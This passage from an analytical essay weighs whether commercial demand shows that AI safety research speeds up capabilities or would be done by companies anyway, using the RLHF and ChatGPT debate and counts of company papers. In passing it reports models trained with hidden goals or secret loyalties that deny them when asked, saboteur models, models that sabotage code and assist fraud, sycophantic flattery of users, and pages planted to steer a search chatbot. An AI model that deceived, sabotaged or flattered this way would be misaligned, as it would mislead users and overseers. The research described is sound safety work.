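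The rule is narrower than a ban on research with high capability externalities, though some people welcomed it as one. As one reader objected at the time, it excludes only work that makes a system safer by making it less incompetent. A tool that showed how a model works could pass even if it turned out to be more useful for capabilities than for safety. The call explicitly welcomes methods for interpreting a model's internal logic, and even methods for improving performance by adapting that logic. The rule therefore excludes projects that use capability as a means to safety, but can allow projects with capability externalities, meaning those that increase capability as a by-product. A funder could close this gap by also asking applicants for the second measurement that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend.

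NSF's call also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, without giving a reason. This exclusion would be hard to justify as a way to avoid capability research, because Ren and colleagues later found that resistance to jailbreaks did not rise with capability.

### When demand and capability come apart

Unlearning is training that removes particular knowledge from a model, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous. AI companies have good reasons to want it. A model that helped somebody build a weapon would be a disaster for the company as well as the victims, and governments have taken an interest. Ren and colleagues, for example, took their definition of weaponization capabilities from a US executive action and state legislation. But if unlearning works as intended, the model knows less than before, so the direct gain in capability is zero or negative. A funder who took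 commercial demand for unlearning as a sign that it was capability research would be wrong.

Much of what companies need to comply with the law is similar. A bank that uses a model to assess loans wants to be sure that the model doesn't discriminate by race or sex. Discrim-Eval tests decisions of this kind, and its correlation with capability was low, so a bank can't count on a more capable model to be fairer. There is also no obvious reason why making a model fairer would make it more capable. The work could still bring the AI company revenue, because the bank may buy a model that it would otherwise have had to refuse. Any acceleration of capabilities would then have to come from the company's larger budget.

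It is harder to prove that research with no buyer has raised capabilities, but there are plausible cases. GPQA is a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry that are difficult to answer even with a search engine. Its creators hoped it would enable realistic experiments in scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. A test with that safety purpose needs no commercial customer, but GPQA has also become a measure of capability. In 2024 Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.78 between GPQA and general capability, and in 2026 Wang and colleagues used it as one of their two measures of what models know.

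Ren and colleagues argue that a popular benchmark acts as a competition between developers and affects where effort and money go. If so, GPQA may have helped developers improve their models' scientific reasoning, though nobody seems to have measured by how much. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* distinguishes benchmarks on which researchers try to raise scores from diagnostic ones, which show whether a model has crossed some threshold. A test of whether a model can help make a weapon is normally diagnostic, and gives a developer less to aim for. When a team proposes a new evaluation, a funder can ask which kind it is, whether or not a company wants it.

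The evidence that interpretability research speeds up capabilities is mostly speculation. In an online discussion, one participant predicted that it would inspire researchers to invent better model designs, and cited a paper from December 2022 as an early example. Hendrycks said in the same discussion that he could not name a case in which interpretability research had made a leading model more accurate. If the prediction comes true, commercial demand will have been a poor warning sign, because some of the relevant work is on small models, an area the AI Risk Mitigation Fund thought companies largely neglected.

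### Hendrycks and Christiano on avoiding externalities

That discussion took place after the release of ChatGPT, and much of it was an argument between Hendrycks and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher known for early work on RLHF. Christiano accepted that a good deal of safety research, such as robustness and RLHF, also makes AI systems more useful. But he thought avoiding such research for that reason would be a bad idea, because the loss of realistic approaches to safety would far outweigh the benefit of small delays in AI adoption.

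Hendrycks replied that researchers don't have to make this sacrifice. He said that most work on robustness against deliberate attack improves safety without making models more accurate in general, as does work on transparency, anomaly detection and honesty. He agreed that the balance between safety and capabilities ultimately matters most. But he did not trust researchers to judge it case by case, because they are uncertain, compete with one another, and have strong incentives to persuade themselves that capability work is good for safety. He preferred the simpler aim of minimizing general capability externalities, which others could check. As a warning, he cited OpenAI's alignment team, whose work he believed had made ChatGPT arrive much earlier.

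Christiano disputed that the work on Hendrycks's list was free of side effects. Unreliability keeps AI out of many applications, so any research that made real systems more robust would make AI products more valuable. Companies such as Google hesitated to deploy systems that confidently said false things, so progress on honesty would also be worth a lot commercially. In his view, machine learning tends to advance by solving problems people actually have, and a safety researcher who avoided every such problem would have little realistic work left.

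Christiano also objected to judging research by its ratio of safety to capabilities. One unit of safety progress with no effect on capabilities has an infinite ratio, but he would rather have ten units of safety with one unit of capabilities. He would instead subtract X from the safety progress for each unit of acceleration, where X is the harm of that unit relative to the good done by a unit of safety. This has the same form as S − H in the formula for a grant. The larger project is worth 10 − X and the smaller one is worth 1, so the larger project is better if X is less than 9.

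Christiano thought the acceleration was small. If 10% of AI researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about externalities, he expected they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. He thought even an extra 10% of researchers working on capabilities would add only about 3%, because they would get in one another's way and because progress depends so much on computing power. He called this a rough argument and said that people should look at the facts of each case.

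Hendrycks replied that he and Christiano meant different things by "capabilities". He was concerned with abilities that help with almost everything, such as reasoning and planning, not whatever makes a product more valuable. He acknowledged that safety helps sell products and could therefore lead to dangerous systems sooner, but he considered this effect very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. Anyone who refused to do safety research for that reason would also have to stop discussing AI risks in public, since that attracts investment too.

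They agreed on more than one would expect from their argument. Christiano was sympathetic to the view that safety researchers should not build larger models sooner just to study them, because doing so would speed up AI capabilities deliberately and much of the work can wait. Both also thought that when safety research makes products more attractive, this speeds up capabilities very little.

If these claims are right, neither definition of "capabilities" gives a funder much reason to treat commercial demand as a sign of harm. Under Hendrycks's definition, demand is misleading because companies would pay for robustness and honesty that don't make a model more intelligent. If a capability is anything that makes AI more valuable, demand identifies capability externalities almost by definition, but most of them are small.

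But this assessment may be out of date, because Christiano's estimate was about human researchers, and companies now have much more to gain from AI systems that can do research. If lack of trust stops a company from handing more of its research to agents, a method that makes agents trustworthy could accelerate progress far more than one that reassures a customer such as a bank. Hendrycks similarly said that if robustness research ever became the best way to raise accuracy on ImageNet, capabilities researchers would flood into it, and safety researchers should move on to something else.

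A funder can therefore learn more from who the buyer is than from whether there is one. If a payment company wants the cheating detector to protect its customers, that shows little more than that the detector is useful. The reviewers would have a much better reason to cut the detector's score if the people who train an AI company's next model asked for it.

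## Does commercial demand show that companies would do the work anyway?

The reviewers also marked the cheating detector down for neglectedness, because they expected the payment company to build it. But they knew only that the company wanted it. A company that wants a method may still wait for someone else to develop it, develop it years late, or build only the part that protects its own revenue. A funder who uses the demand rule to avoid waste assumes that such cases are rare, and so that a_S, the additional share of a project's safety gain, is low when there is demand for the project.

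Nobody can observe what companies would have done without a grant, but we can compare what they had reason to want with what they later published.

### What three companies published

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, made this comparison for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They looked for technical research that makes AI systems less likely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accident. They searched the companies' websites and a large preprint server, where they selected papers with certain safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the three companies. They found 80 papers from January 2022 to July 2024, assigned each to the best fit among eleven areas, and tentatively forecast how the companies' interest in each area would change over the next few years.

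| Area | Papers | Share | Forecast of company interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback, including RLHF | 31 | 39% | Little reason to fall |
| Interpretability | 19 | 24% | Little reason to fall |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% | Little reason to fall |
| Safety evaluations (tests for dangerous abilities or tendencies) | 9 | 11% | Little reason to fall |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% | Some rise |
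| Honest AI | 3 | 4% | Some rise |
| Safety by design (alternatives to today's deep learning that would be safer from the start) | 2 | 3% | Stay low |
| Unlearning | 2 | 3% | Some rise |
| Model organisms of misalignment (models deliberately given a flaw for study) | 1 | 1% | Stay low |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% | Stay low |
| Control (preventing harm from a model that may be working against its developer) | 0 | 0% | Some rise, if outsiders show that it works |

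The forecasts are based on three incentives for companies to do safety research. A good reputation helps a company attract customers and staff, and safety research can prevent embarrassing accidents. Regulation may require a company to show that its systems are safe or that it can explain their decisions. And some safety research makes a product more useful. RLHF serves all three incentives because it makes chatbots less offensive, less likely to give unlawful advice and, above all, much more helpful. Usefulness is the incentive most closely tied to commercial demand, although a bad reputation or strict regulation can also reduce a company's sales.

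Delaney and colleagues deliberately left out the values of the companies' leaders and staff. All three companies were founded partly to reduce large-scale risks from AI, but it was unclear how such values would affect the choice between research areas, and the profit motive might grow stronger as more money came to depend on AI.

Even within these 80 papers, demand and output match only loosely. Delaney and colleagues thought honest AI would be extremely valuable to companies for its usefulness alone, since a hospital can't rely on a system that tells doctors what they want to hear. Yet they found only three papers on it, compared with 19 on interpretability, whose economic benefits they called indirect. Most of the interpretability papers came from Anthropic, and the researchers suggest that the company's history and values may explain them better than incentives do. One participant in the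 discussion of the forum post *A rocket interpretability analogy* likewise saw no need to assume that a hidden interest in capabilities explained the field's popularity.

Methods within an area can also differ greatly in ways that the area's total doesn't show. Work on human feedback includes RLHF, which companies can use immediately, and debate, in which two copies of an AI system criticise each other's reasoning before a human judge. Debate was far from ready for use, and Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on methods that would bring benefits sooner and more reliably. A funder who ruled out the whole area because of the 39% would have ruled out debate as well.

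The counts are rough. They leave out work the companies did not publish, and the study warns that this probably understates robustness research in particular, because publishing a defence can help attackers. The search also missed published work. Google DeepMind had developed Melting Pot, a set of tests of how AI agents cooperate, but the papers on it did not meet the search criteria, so the zero for multi-agent safety is too low. A reader who knew the interpretability field complained that the study had missed about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability work. The study had counted short research updates by Anthropic because Anthropic's website called them papers, but left out comparable blog posts by Google DeepMind. An earlier version had missed other papers because of a coding error. The numbers are so small that one more paper on unlearning would have raised that area's total by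 half.

### Checking the forecasts

The forecast for model organisms was the most clearly wrong. Delaney and colleagues had good reasons to expect little interest. Customers don't ask for deliberately flawed models, and news of them might alarm the public or encourage regulation. A company that demonstrably knows how its products can go wrong may also be more likely to lose a negligence case. Delaney and colleagues did acknowledge that Anthropic, whose researchers had pioneered the method, might continue with it anyway.

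Anthropic greatly expanded this work. In *Auditing hidden objectives* (March 2025), it trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and had four teams of researchers investigate the model without knowing the goal. Later that year, Anthropic tested ways of detecting lies on 32 deliberately flawed models, according to the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025). *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 models with hidden traits, such as a secret loyalty or an opposition to AI regulation, which the models do not admit to when asked.

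The incentive analysis had overlooked a use for such models inside the company. AI companies began to audit their models for hidden misbehaviour before release, and *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes these audits as an increasingly important part of safety cases, the arguments companies make that a model is safe to deploy. But an audit that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would have caught an existing problem, and one way to check is to run it on a model with a known flaw. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's own audit this way in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an automated auditor identified three models trained to sabotage the company and did not flag two harmless ones. The test was fairly easy because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

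There are at least two possible explanations for the failed prediction. One is that research can acquire uses that nobody foresaw, in which case any company that audits its models will eventually want model organisms. Another is that Anthropic's staff think the work is important, in which case other companies may never do much of it. Most of this evidence comes from one company, so it can't show which explanation is right. Under either one, a funder who supported model organisms in 2024 because they believed companies had no reason to want them would probably have overestimated how much of the work depended on their funding.

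The low forecast for multi-agent safety has been more accurate. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* has more than 50 entries dated from January 2025 to July 2026, and only one is mainly about how AI agents behave as a group. That study, from April 2026, found that teams of agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. Google DeepMind has helped pay for outside research through the joint call on multi-agent safety. This suggests a company can want results in a field without planning to produce them all itself.

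Safety by design also stayed low. None of the entries on Anthropic's blog is about building AI on a different basis from deep learning. This area includes agent foundations, the attempt to define concepts such as agency and optimization precisely in mathematical terms. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), which counts papers across the whole field, agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. The 2020 share may be unreliable, since the paper warns that percentages are unstable in years with fewer than 50 safety papers.

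Some research on safety by design had government funding despite a lack of interest from companies. ARIA, the British research agency, had committed £59 million to a programme on AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety, and Delaney and colleagues noted that this topic would get plenty of attention whatever companies did. A funder that looks only at commercial demand will miss government funding, which can also make a grant unnecessary.

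Companies took more interest in honesty, as Delaney and colleagues expected, but partly for a different reason. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) discusses a method OpenAI developed in which a model follows its main answer with a "confession" that reports its own misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest*, training rewards the main answer for all the usual qualities but the confession only for honesty. Delaney and colleagues had expected companies to work on honesty mainly because it makes products more dependable, but much of the new work, including Anthropic's, is at least as much about finding out what a model has done or is trying to do. Some of this research counts against their forecast for model organisms, since Anthropic used deliberately dishonest models to test its lie detectors.

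Research on removing dangerous knowledge increased too. In August 2025 Anthropic described removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's training data. In December it published a way to concentrate dangerous knowledge in one part of a model, which developers can then delete, and in July 2026 a way to build models with modules of knowledge that can be switched on or off. Delaney and colleagues predicted this interest better than they predicted the methods, since they had thought that filtering the training data would probably work less well than removing the knowledge afterwards. The field is still small. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 10 to 50 full-time researchers work in it, supported by charities and governments as well as companies, compared with more than 500 on the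 routine work of adjusting models' behaviour through training.

The forecasts for control and power-seeking were also broadly right. Between November 2025 and June 2026, Anthropic published several studies of how to monitor or restrain models that might be trying to cause harm, and in July 2026 it described models from several developers sabotaging code and assisting fraud. For control, Delaney and colleagues had expected companies to follow if outside researchers first showed that the approach was promising. Demand that arises this way is poor evidence that the early outside work was unnecessary.

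Six of the seven forecasts for the smaller areas were therefore about right. But the four predicted rises were easy to get right, because those areas started with at most three papers each and companies were soon publishing more alignment research overall. Anthropic's blog, for example, lists 11 entries for 2024 and 37 for 2025. The three forecasts of continued neglect were riskier, and one was wrong.

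The forecasts also don't cover what companies will do within an area. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, a widely used tool for picking out concepts inside a model, and gave research on them a lower priority. Within a few months, a grant for work on sparse autoencoders could have become much more likely to fund research that companies would not have done anyway, even though companies still wanted interpretability as much as before.

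### Critch's ratings

An earlier set of forecasts relied more directly on commercial demand. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), AI safety researcher Andrew Critch gave ten areas of AI research scores out of ten for how neglected they were in 2015 and 2020 and would be in 2030. He called the scores entirely subjective but gave reasons for them. Six of the areas are especially relevant here.

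| Area | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect expected in 2030 | Critch's main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning, which includes RLHF | 1 | 0 | Advertisers have always needed it |
| Robustness in changing conditions | 3 | 1 | Companies need it to release products |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 4 | 0 | It provides useful training for learning algorithms |
| Interpretability | 6 | 2 | It helps companies develop products faster |
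| Minimizing side effects | 5 | 4 | The law pays too little attention to harms with several causes |
| Agent foundations | 8 | 7 | Few people work on it, and academic interest has hardly grown |

Most of these forecasts look accurate so far. Preference learning roughly corresponds to human feedback, which was the largest area in Delaney and colleagues' study. According to *Whose Safety?*, robustness and three related topics rose from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025. If anything, Critch was too optimistic about agent foundations, which shrank as a share of the field. Interpretability is harder to judge. Its share of safety papers fell from 55.9% to 32.5%, but the field grew so much that the number of interpretability papers may still have risen, and two of the three companies in Delaney and colleagues' study went on to publish a good deal of interpretability research in 2025.

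Critch's forecast of growing interest in multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several AI agents together by trial and error, is compatible with the low output on multi-agent safety. He was rating the whole field, not just the part concerned with safety. He expected interest to grow because agents that learn alongside one another keep creating new challenges for one another, but he did not expect researchers in the field to give much more attention to the effects on society. Companies may want better multi-agent systems very much and still do little research on their dangers. In the example of the cheating detector, a payment company's interest in better agents would not show that it was going to build the detector.

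Critch also thought that some of the work companies want does little to prevent a catastrophe. He gave robustness and preference learning one out of ten for helpfulness, because he expected progress in them mostly to bring products to market sooner. Christiano questioned this in the comments. He suspected that Critch was assuming companies release a product as soon as it reaches a fixed level of reliability. If companies did that, a grant for reliability research would change the release date but not how safe the product was at release.

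Christiano suggested that companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed. Suppose a company releases a product when its scores for speed and reliability add up to 10. Without the research, it would release a product that scores 5 on each. With the research, reliability reaches 7 when speed is only 3, so the company releases a slower but safer product. Part of that safety gain would not have happened without the research, even though the company wanted reliability all along. Critch replied that reliability matters so much in real deployment decisions that treating it as the only factor is roughly correct. Neither offered data, and the answer probably varies between products. A maker of surgical robots may have a fixed standard of reliability, while a chatbot developer has more freedom to trade it for other qualities.

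### What companies leave to universities

Delaney and colleagues looked only at companies' research on making AI systems safe before release. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) also covers research on what happens once products are in use, and compares companies with universities. It identifies 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. When a paper had authors from several institutions, each institution received credit in proportion to its number of authors.

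The companies were paying attention to safety in general. About 16% of their generative AI papers were on safety and reliability, compared with 12% of the universities'. But Strauss and colleagues found that companies concentrated on training models to behave well and on testing them, mostly before release. Universities had come to do most of the research on ethics and bias. Only about 4% of the companies' generative AI papers, and 6% of the universities', dealt with any of eight areas the researchers considered high-risk once a product is in use, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion.

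Companies produced about 30% of the papers in the whole sample, but their share varied widely by area. They produced 46% of the papers on accuracy, which covers invented facts and coding errors (24 papers, against 28 from universities), but only 13% of those on misinformation (8, against 53). This is what one would expect if companies respond to demand, because invented facts annoy paying customers, while the harm from misinformation falls mostly on other people.

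Medicine and finance fit this explanation less well. Hospitals and banks pay for AI and have strong reasons to want it to be reliable, yet companies produced only 9 of the 62 medical papers and 9 of the 45 on finance. Companies may have done more of this work for particular clients without publishing it. The study also relied on an imperfect method, searching titles and abstracts for certain words, such as "hospital" and "clinician" for medicine. But if the pattern is real, AI companies may not publish research even when wealthy customers clearly need it.

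Strauss and colleagues attribute the gaps both to money and to a concern with existential risk, which they think led companies to study speculative dangers in the model itself instead of the harm that products were already doing. Many safety funders would disagree about which dangers matter more, but this explanation is further evidence that values influence what companies research, which an analysis of incentives can't capture.

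### Why companies may not supply what they want

The simplest reason companies may not fund work they want is that each would get too little of the benefit. Suppose ten companies would each gain £50,000 from a good cheating detector that costs £150,000 to develop. Together they would gain £500,000, but none would develop it alone if the others could copy it. A funder who asked them would find ten eager customers and might conclude that the project didn't need a grant.

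This problem is severe in multi-agent safety. When a single AI system fails, everyone knows whose it was, but if agents from two companies cause a loss together, it may not be clear which company to blame. Neither company can then improve its reputation much by preventing the loss. Delaney and colleagues add that unclear responsibility makes such failures harder to regulate. The companies might also have to test their systems together, which raises worries about trade secrets and competition law.

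Companies also have limited staff. Arb Research estimated that safety teams made up less than 5% of the workforce at each of five large AI companies, and less than 1% at one of them. A safety team with more good ideas than people has to choose among them, as a funder does, so some of the work it wants will have to wait. AI may reduce this problem. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its AI agents had outperformed human researchers on one open problem in alignment. If agents can do the same in other areas, companies will be able to do more of the research they already want, and commercial demand will become better evidence that the work would happen without a grant.

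Even when a company does the research, nobody else may see it. In *Announcing*, a post about OpenAI's new blog for alignment research, a member of the company's alignment team recalled finding more safety research at the company than expected. Much of it had no suitable place to be published because it was too short or informal for OpenAI's main blog. A new blog can solve that problem, but other reasons for not publishing are harder to remove. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that companies published less in 2024 than in 2023. The decline was especially steep at Google DeepMind, which may have been holding back research for competitive reasons. Strauss and colleagues also argue that detailed records of how people use a product can reveal bias or manipulation that might expose the company to lawsuits. This gives companies with strong evidence of harm a reason not to publish it.

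If a leading company keeps its research secret, such as its work on a detector, a grant to repeat that research can still make other companies' models much safer. A funder can infer from commercial demand that the first company had a reason to do the work, but not whether the others will ever learn the results.

Timing also matters. In October 2023 Anthropic published a study showing that AI assistants often give users pleasing but inaccurate answers, and that training on human feedback may contribute to this. In 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, one of its main models, because it flattered users so much. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a critical forum post, attributes the problem to training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI has since written that a model can become too agreeable when training relies too heavily on people's preferences.

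Commercial demand gave the company reasons both to reduce flattery and to encourage it. Customers want accurate answers, but they also rate flattering answers highly, and the company sees those ratings sooner. The flattery became a commercial problem only when it was bad enough to embarrass the company, well over a year after a competitor had published research on it.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another problem, this one found earlier in a product's life. During internal use, a model that can work on a task for a long time failed in ways that the existing tests had not caught. OpenAI suspended access and used what it had learned to develop new tests. In one sense this supports the demand rule, because the company did the work without waiting for a grant. But it did so only after the failures had occurred. That may be soon enough when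 a company can withdraw the model and repair the damage. When a failure can't be reversed, earlier research would be worth much more, even if a company would eventually have done it.

A company may also prefer research that gives welcome answers. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep developing safety evaluations, since regulators increasingly ask for them and good results are useful publicity. But a company that designs its own tests can make them look rigorous while keeping them easy to pass. Hiring outside evaluators doesn't fully solve this, because easier tests may win them more work. Delaney and colleagues therefore thought governments and charities might need to support evaluations however much companies spent on them.

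The choice of which results to report can have the same effect. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an analysis by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that companies should report what a model can do both with and without its safeguards. Tests without the safeguards show how much harm the model could do if they failed, and tests with them show whether they work. The analysis found worrying gaps in leading companies' reports. A company can carry out many evaluations and still leave out the results that outsiders most need, and a funder who only counted evaluations would not notice. Similarly, a payment company that built its own cheating detector could test it only on the kinds of fraud it already knew how to catch, and truthfully report excellent results.

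## If companies would have done the work anyway, does the acceleration disappear too?

When a company wants a piece of research but is slow to do it, a grant mostly makes the result arrive earlier, by an amount called the time advance. If the payment company would have finished its cheating detector in three years and the university team can finish one in a year, the time advance is two years. Any new abilities the method gives agents also arrive two years early. This side effect can matter even if the world would end up in the same place without the grant, because much could change in those two years.

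The longest argument about whether such an advance matters concerns RLHF. Safety researchers at OpenAI adapted it to language models, and the company then used it to train ChatGPT, which set off a rush of investment in AI. If other companies would soon have done the same, those researchers may have accelerated AI very little, but then it is unclear what good their work did.

### From video games to ChatGPT

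The idea of training AI on human judgements did not come from safety research. The history in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) begins with TAMER, a method in which people scored an agent's actions as it learned. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) cites more than a dozen earlier papers on learning from ratings or preferences, and follows the same basic approach as two of them.

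Their contribution was to make it work on much harder tasks. The team came from OpenAI and DeepMind, and they did the work partly because they worried that an AI system will pursue a badly specified goal instead of what people want. A person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and picked the better clip. One neural network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices. Another, the agent, learned by trial and error to behave in ways the reward model would score highly. People had to judge less than 1% of what the agent did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

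OpenAI then moved on to language. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) needed only 5,000 comparisons to train a model to continue a text in a cheerful or descriptive style. Summarizing was harder, and models trained on 60,000 comparisons copied whole sentences from the original. Raters liked these summaries, perhaps because they were judging by simple rules of thumb.

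The commercial value became obvious with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI's alignment team trained to follow instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the model's answers, mostly to requests from OpenAI's customers. The raters preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. A company could therefore please its users more with a model less than a hundredth of the size. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and announced that it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slightly different data, on a model that had finished its main training early that year (OpenAI, 2022).

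The demand rule would have been little help early on. Paul Christiano says that before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. A funder looking for commercial demand then would have found hardly any, so they would have had no objection to a line of research that managers of the Long-Term Future Fund later singled out for suspicion.

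### Christiano's defence

About two months after ChatGPT's release, Christiano defended his part in this work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He had long expected the simplest workable approach to alignment to be training an AI system to act in ways people judge to be good. He expected this to fail eventually, because people can't always tell whether an action is good. But he thought it would be hard to study such failures, or persuade others to take them seriously, before anyone had built the basic version. More ambitious proposals, such as debate between AI systems, use many of the same technical components.

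He gave two reasons for thinking the work had accelerated AI very little. First, OpenAI developed RLHF before it mattered much commercially, and more people would have had a reason to develop it as its commercial importance grew. Second, companies had substitutes. They could train a model to imitate good answers written by people, which in his view worked nearly as well, and fix the most obvious problems with cruder methods.

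Christiano made what he called a wild guess about how much his work had accelerated AI in total. He thought his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, which included early training of language models as well as RLHF, might have put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten. He guessed that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures agree, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He thought the stronger case against safety researchers was that they had helped to train large language models at all.

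### Habryka's reply

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, compared ChatGPT to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities. He attributed most of its success to RLHF and denied that the RLHF work was bound to happen. Well over a year had passed since GPT-3's release, and he knew of no other capabilities-focused lab that had set up its own RLHF training except Anthropic, which he didn't count because so many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

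He was not quite right about the other laboratories. Before ChatGPT, DeepMind had used RLHF to train GopherCite, which supports its answers with citations, and a chatbot called Sparrow. Lambert includes both in his history. But DeepMind is poor evidence that an unconnected laboratory would have done the work. Its researchers had helped write the 2017 paper, and Geoffrey Irving had moved there after starting a larger team at OpenAI in 2018 to train language models this way. Ouyang and colleagues list other groups that had used human feedback to train systems for translation, dialogue and story generation, which is better evidence for Christiano. The idea was fairly widespread, but it seems nobody outside this circle of colleagues had turned it into a general assistant.

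Christiano objected to counting the $10 billion as a result of ChatGPT. He suspected that if Habryka's way of assigning credit were applied to every important decision, such as Microsoft's willingness to back OpenAI, the credit would add up to far more than 100% of AI investment.

Habryka then explained how he got the figure. He put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023 and guessed that it varied by about 50% from year to year, with half of the variation due to the success of particular products. That half came to $50 billion to $125 billion, so $10 billion would be 8% to 20% of it. Another participant thought these totals much too high and guessed that the major companies would spend about $50 billion in total. By Habryka's method, only $12.5 billion would then be due to the success of particular products, and ChatGPT would have to account for 80% of it.

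When Christiano saw how broadly Habryka defined investment, he was willing to accept an increase of 2% to 5%. But he thought the effect should be measured by how far ChatGPT had moved investment forward in time, not in dollars. He estimated that human-level AI would arrive one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks. He thought the extra money would go more directly towards general AI than most investment does, which might make each dollar three to five times as harmful. He also saw a small chance of a much larger effect through the race between Google and Microsoft.

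The remaining gap between Christiano's and Habryka's estimates is smaller than the tone of their argument suggests, and part of it exists because they were answering different questions. Christiano's estimate of a few days was for his own research, whereas the estimate of weeks was for a company's decision to release a product. A grant is more like the research than the release. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would make RLHF's share of his estimate at least four to eight weeks. A funder who had supported one RLHF team in 2018 would be responsible for only some of that.

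### Would ChatGPT have succeeded without RLHF?

How much of the acceleration to attribute to RLHF depends on what OpenAI could have released without it. Christiano thought a chatbot trained to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect. In his view, ChatGPT caused a sensation because it was easy to use and the public had not noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3.

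Two models OpenAI offered in 2022 allow a rough comparison between imitation and RLHF. The company trained text-davinci-002 to imitate good answers, including the model's own answers that people had rated highly, and trained text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. One participant, who had worked with OpenAI's models most days for a year, noticed a big improvement from the original GPT-3 to text-davinci-002 but a less obvious one after that. Another found conversations with text-davinci-002 unimpressive, but thought ChatGPT was a different class of product the day it came out. Neither experience isolates the effect of RLHF, because OpenAI may have made other changes between models. Text-davinci-002 had also learned from human ratings, so it doesn't show what companies would have achieved without them.

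In a cleaner comparison by Ouyang and colleagues, raters preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time over a model trained only to imitate example answers. That is a clear preference, but it can't show whether customers would have refused to use the other model.

In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot in its search engine Bing that became hostile towards some users. Habryka, relying on an outside writer's guesses about how Microsoft had trained it, argued that the chatbot showed what the best alternative to RLHF looked like. He considered the result commercially unviable. If he was right, companies needed RLHF to make a chatbot they could sell.

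Another participant blamed the Bing chatbot's problems on poor training. It repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and an early Google chatbot trained without RLHF did not, so imitation alone could apparently have produced a much better chatbot than Microsoft's. Habryka was not convinced, and offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix the chatbot using only imitation, the chatbot would still make far worse mistakes than ChatGPT. The Bing chatbot is also harder to compare with ChatGPT because it could search the web, where some users planted pages to influence its answers.

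Someone else suggested, without claiming much expertise, that RLHF may do little to improve a model's good answers but a lot to prevent terrible ones. This would explain why people who used the models for ordinary work saw little difference. It would also support Habryka's view, because a company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries about terrible answers.

Later experience has weakened the case that imitation works nearly as well as RLHF. According to Lambert, many companies still doubted after ChatGPT that they needed RLHF, and several early papers appeared to show that a limited amount of imitation was enough. Later, researchers repeatedly found that RLHF and related methods were hard to do without. Christiano was talking about commercial importance in early 2023 and may have been right at the time, but a funder also has to consider the years that follow.

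### If the harm disappears, what happens to the benefit?

Habryka also objected that, as he recalled from earlier conversations, people who worked on RLHF had defended their work as important because it probably wouldn't happen without them, not because others would do it anyway. Christiano answered that he had always expected somebody to develop RLHF eventually and had thought it valuable to do so sooner. Habryka allowed that he might be misremembering.

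Whoever remembered correctly, the complaint raises a real difficulty. If a defender sets a_C (the additional share of the harm) to zero in the formula for a grant because companies would have done the work anyway, they can't leave a_S (the additional share of the safety gain) at one. This symmetry objection was half of the dilemma that a critic put to Christiano in the exchange described earlier.

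He answered that when and how people make a discovery both matter. By the critic's reasoning, he said, nobody who scaled up language models would have brought general AI any closer, because others would have scaled them up for other purposes.

The reply is convincing, but if it matters that safety researchers get a method sooner, it also matters that companies do. If Christiano counts the benefit of earlier access, he must also count some of the harm, so he needs a reason why getting the method sooner is worth more to safety than to capabilities.

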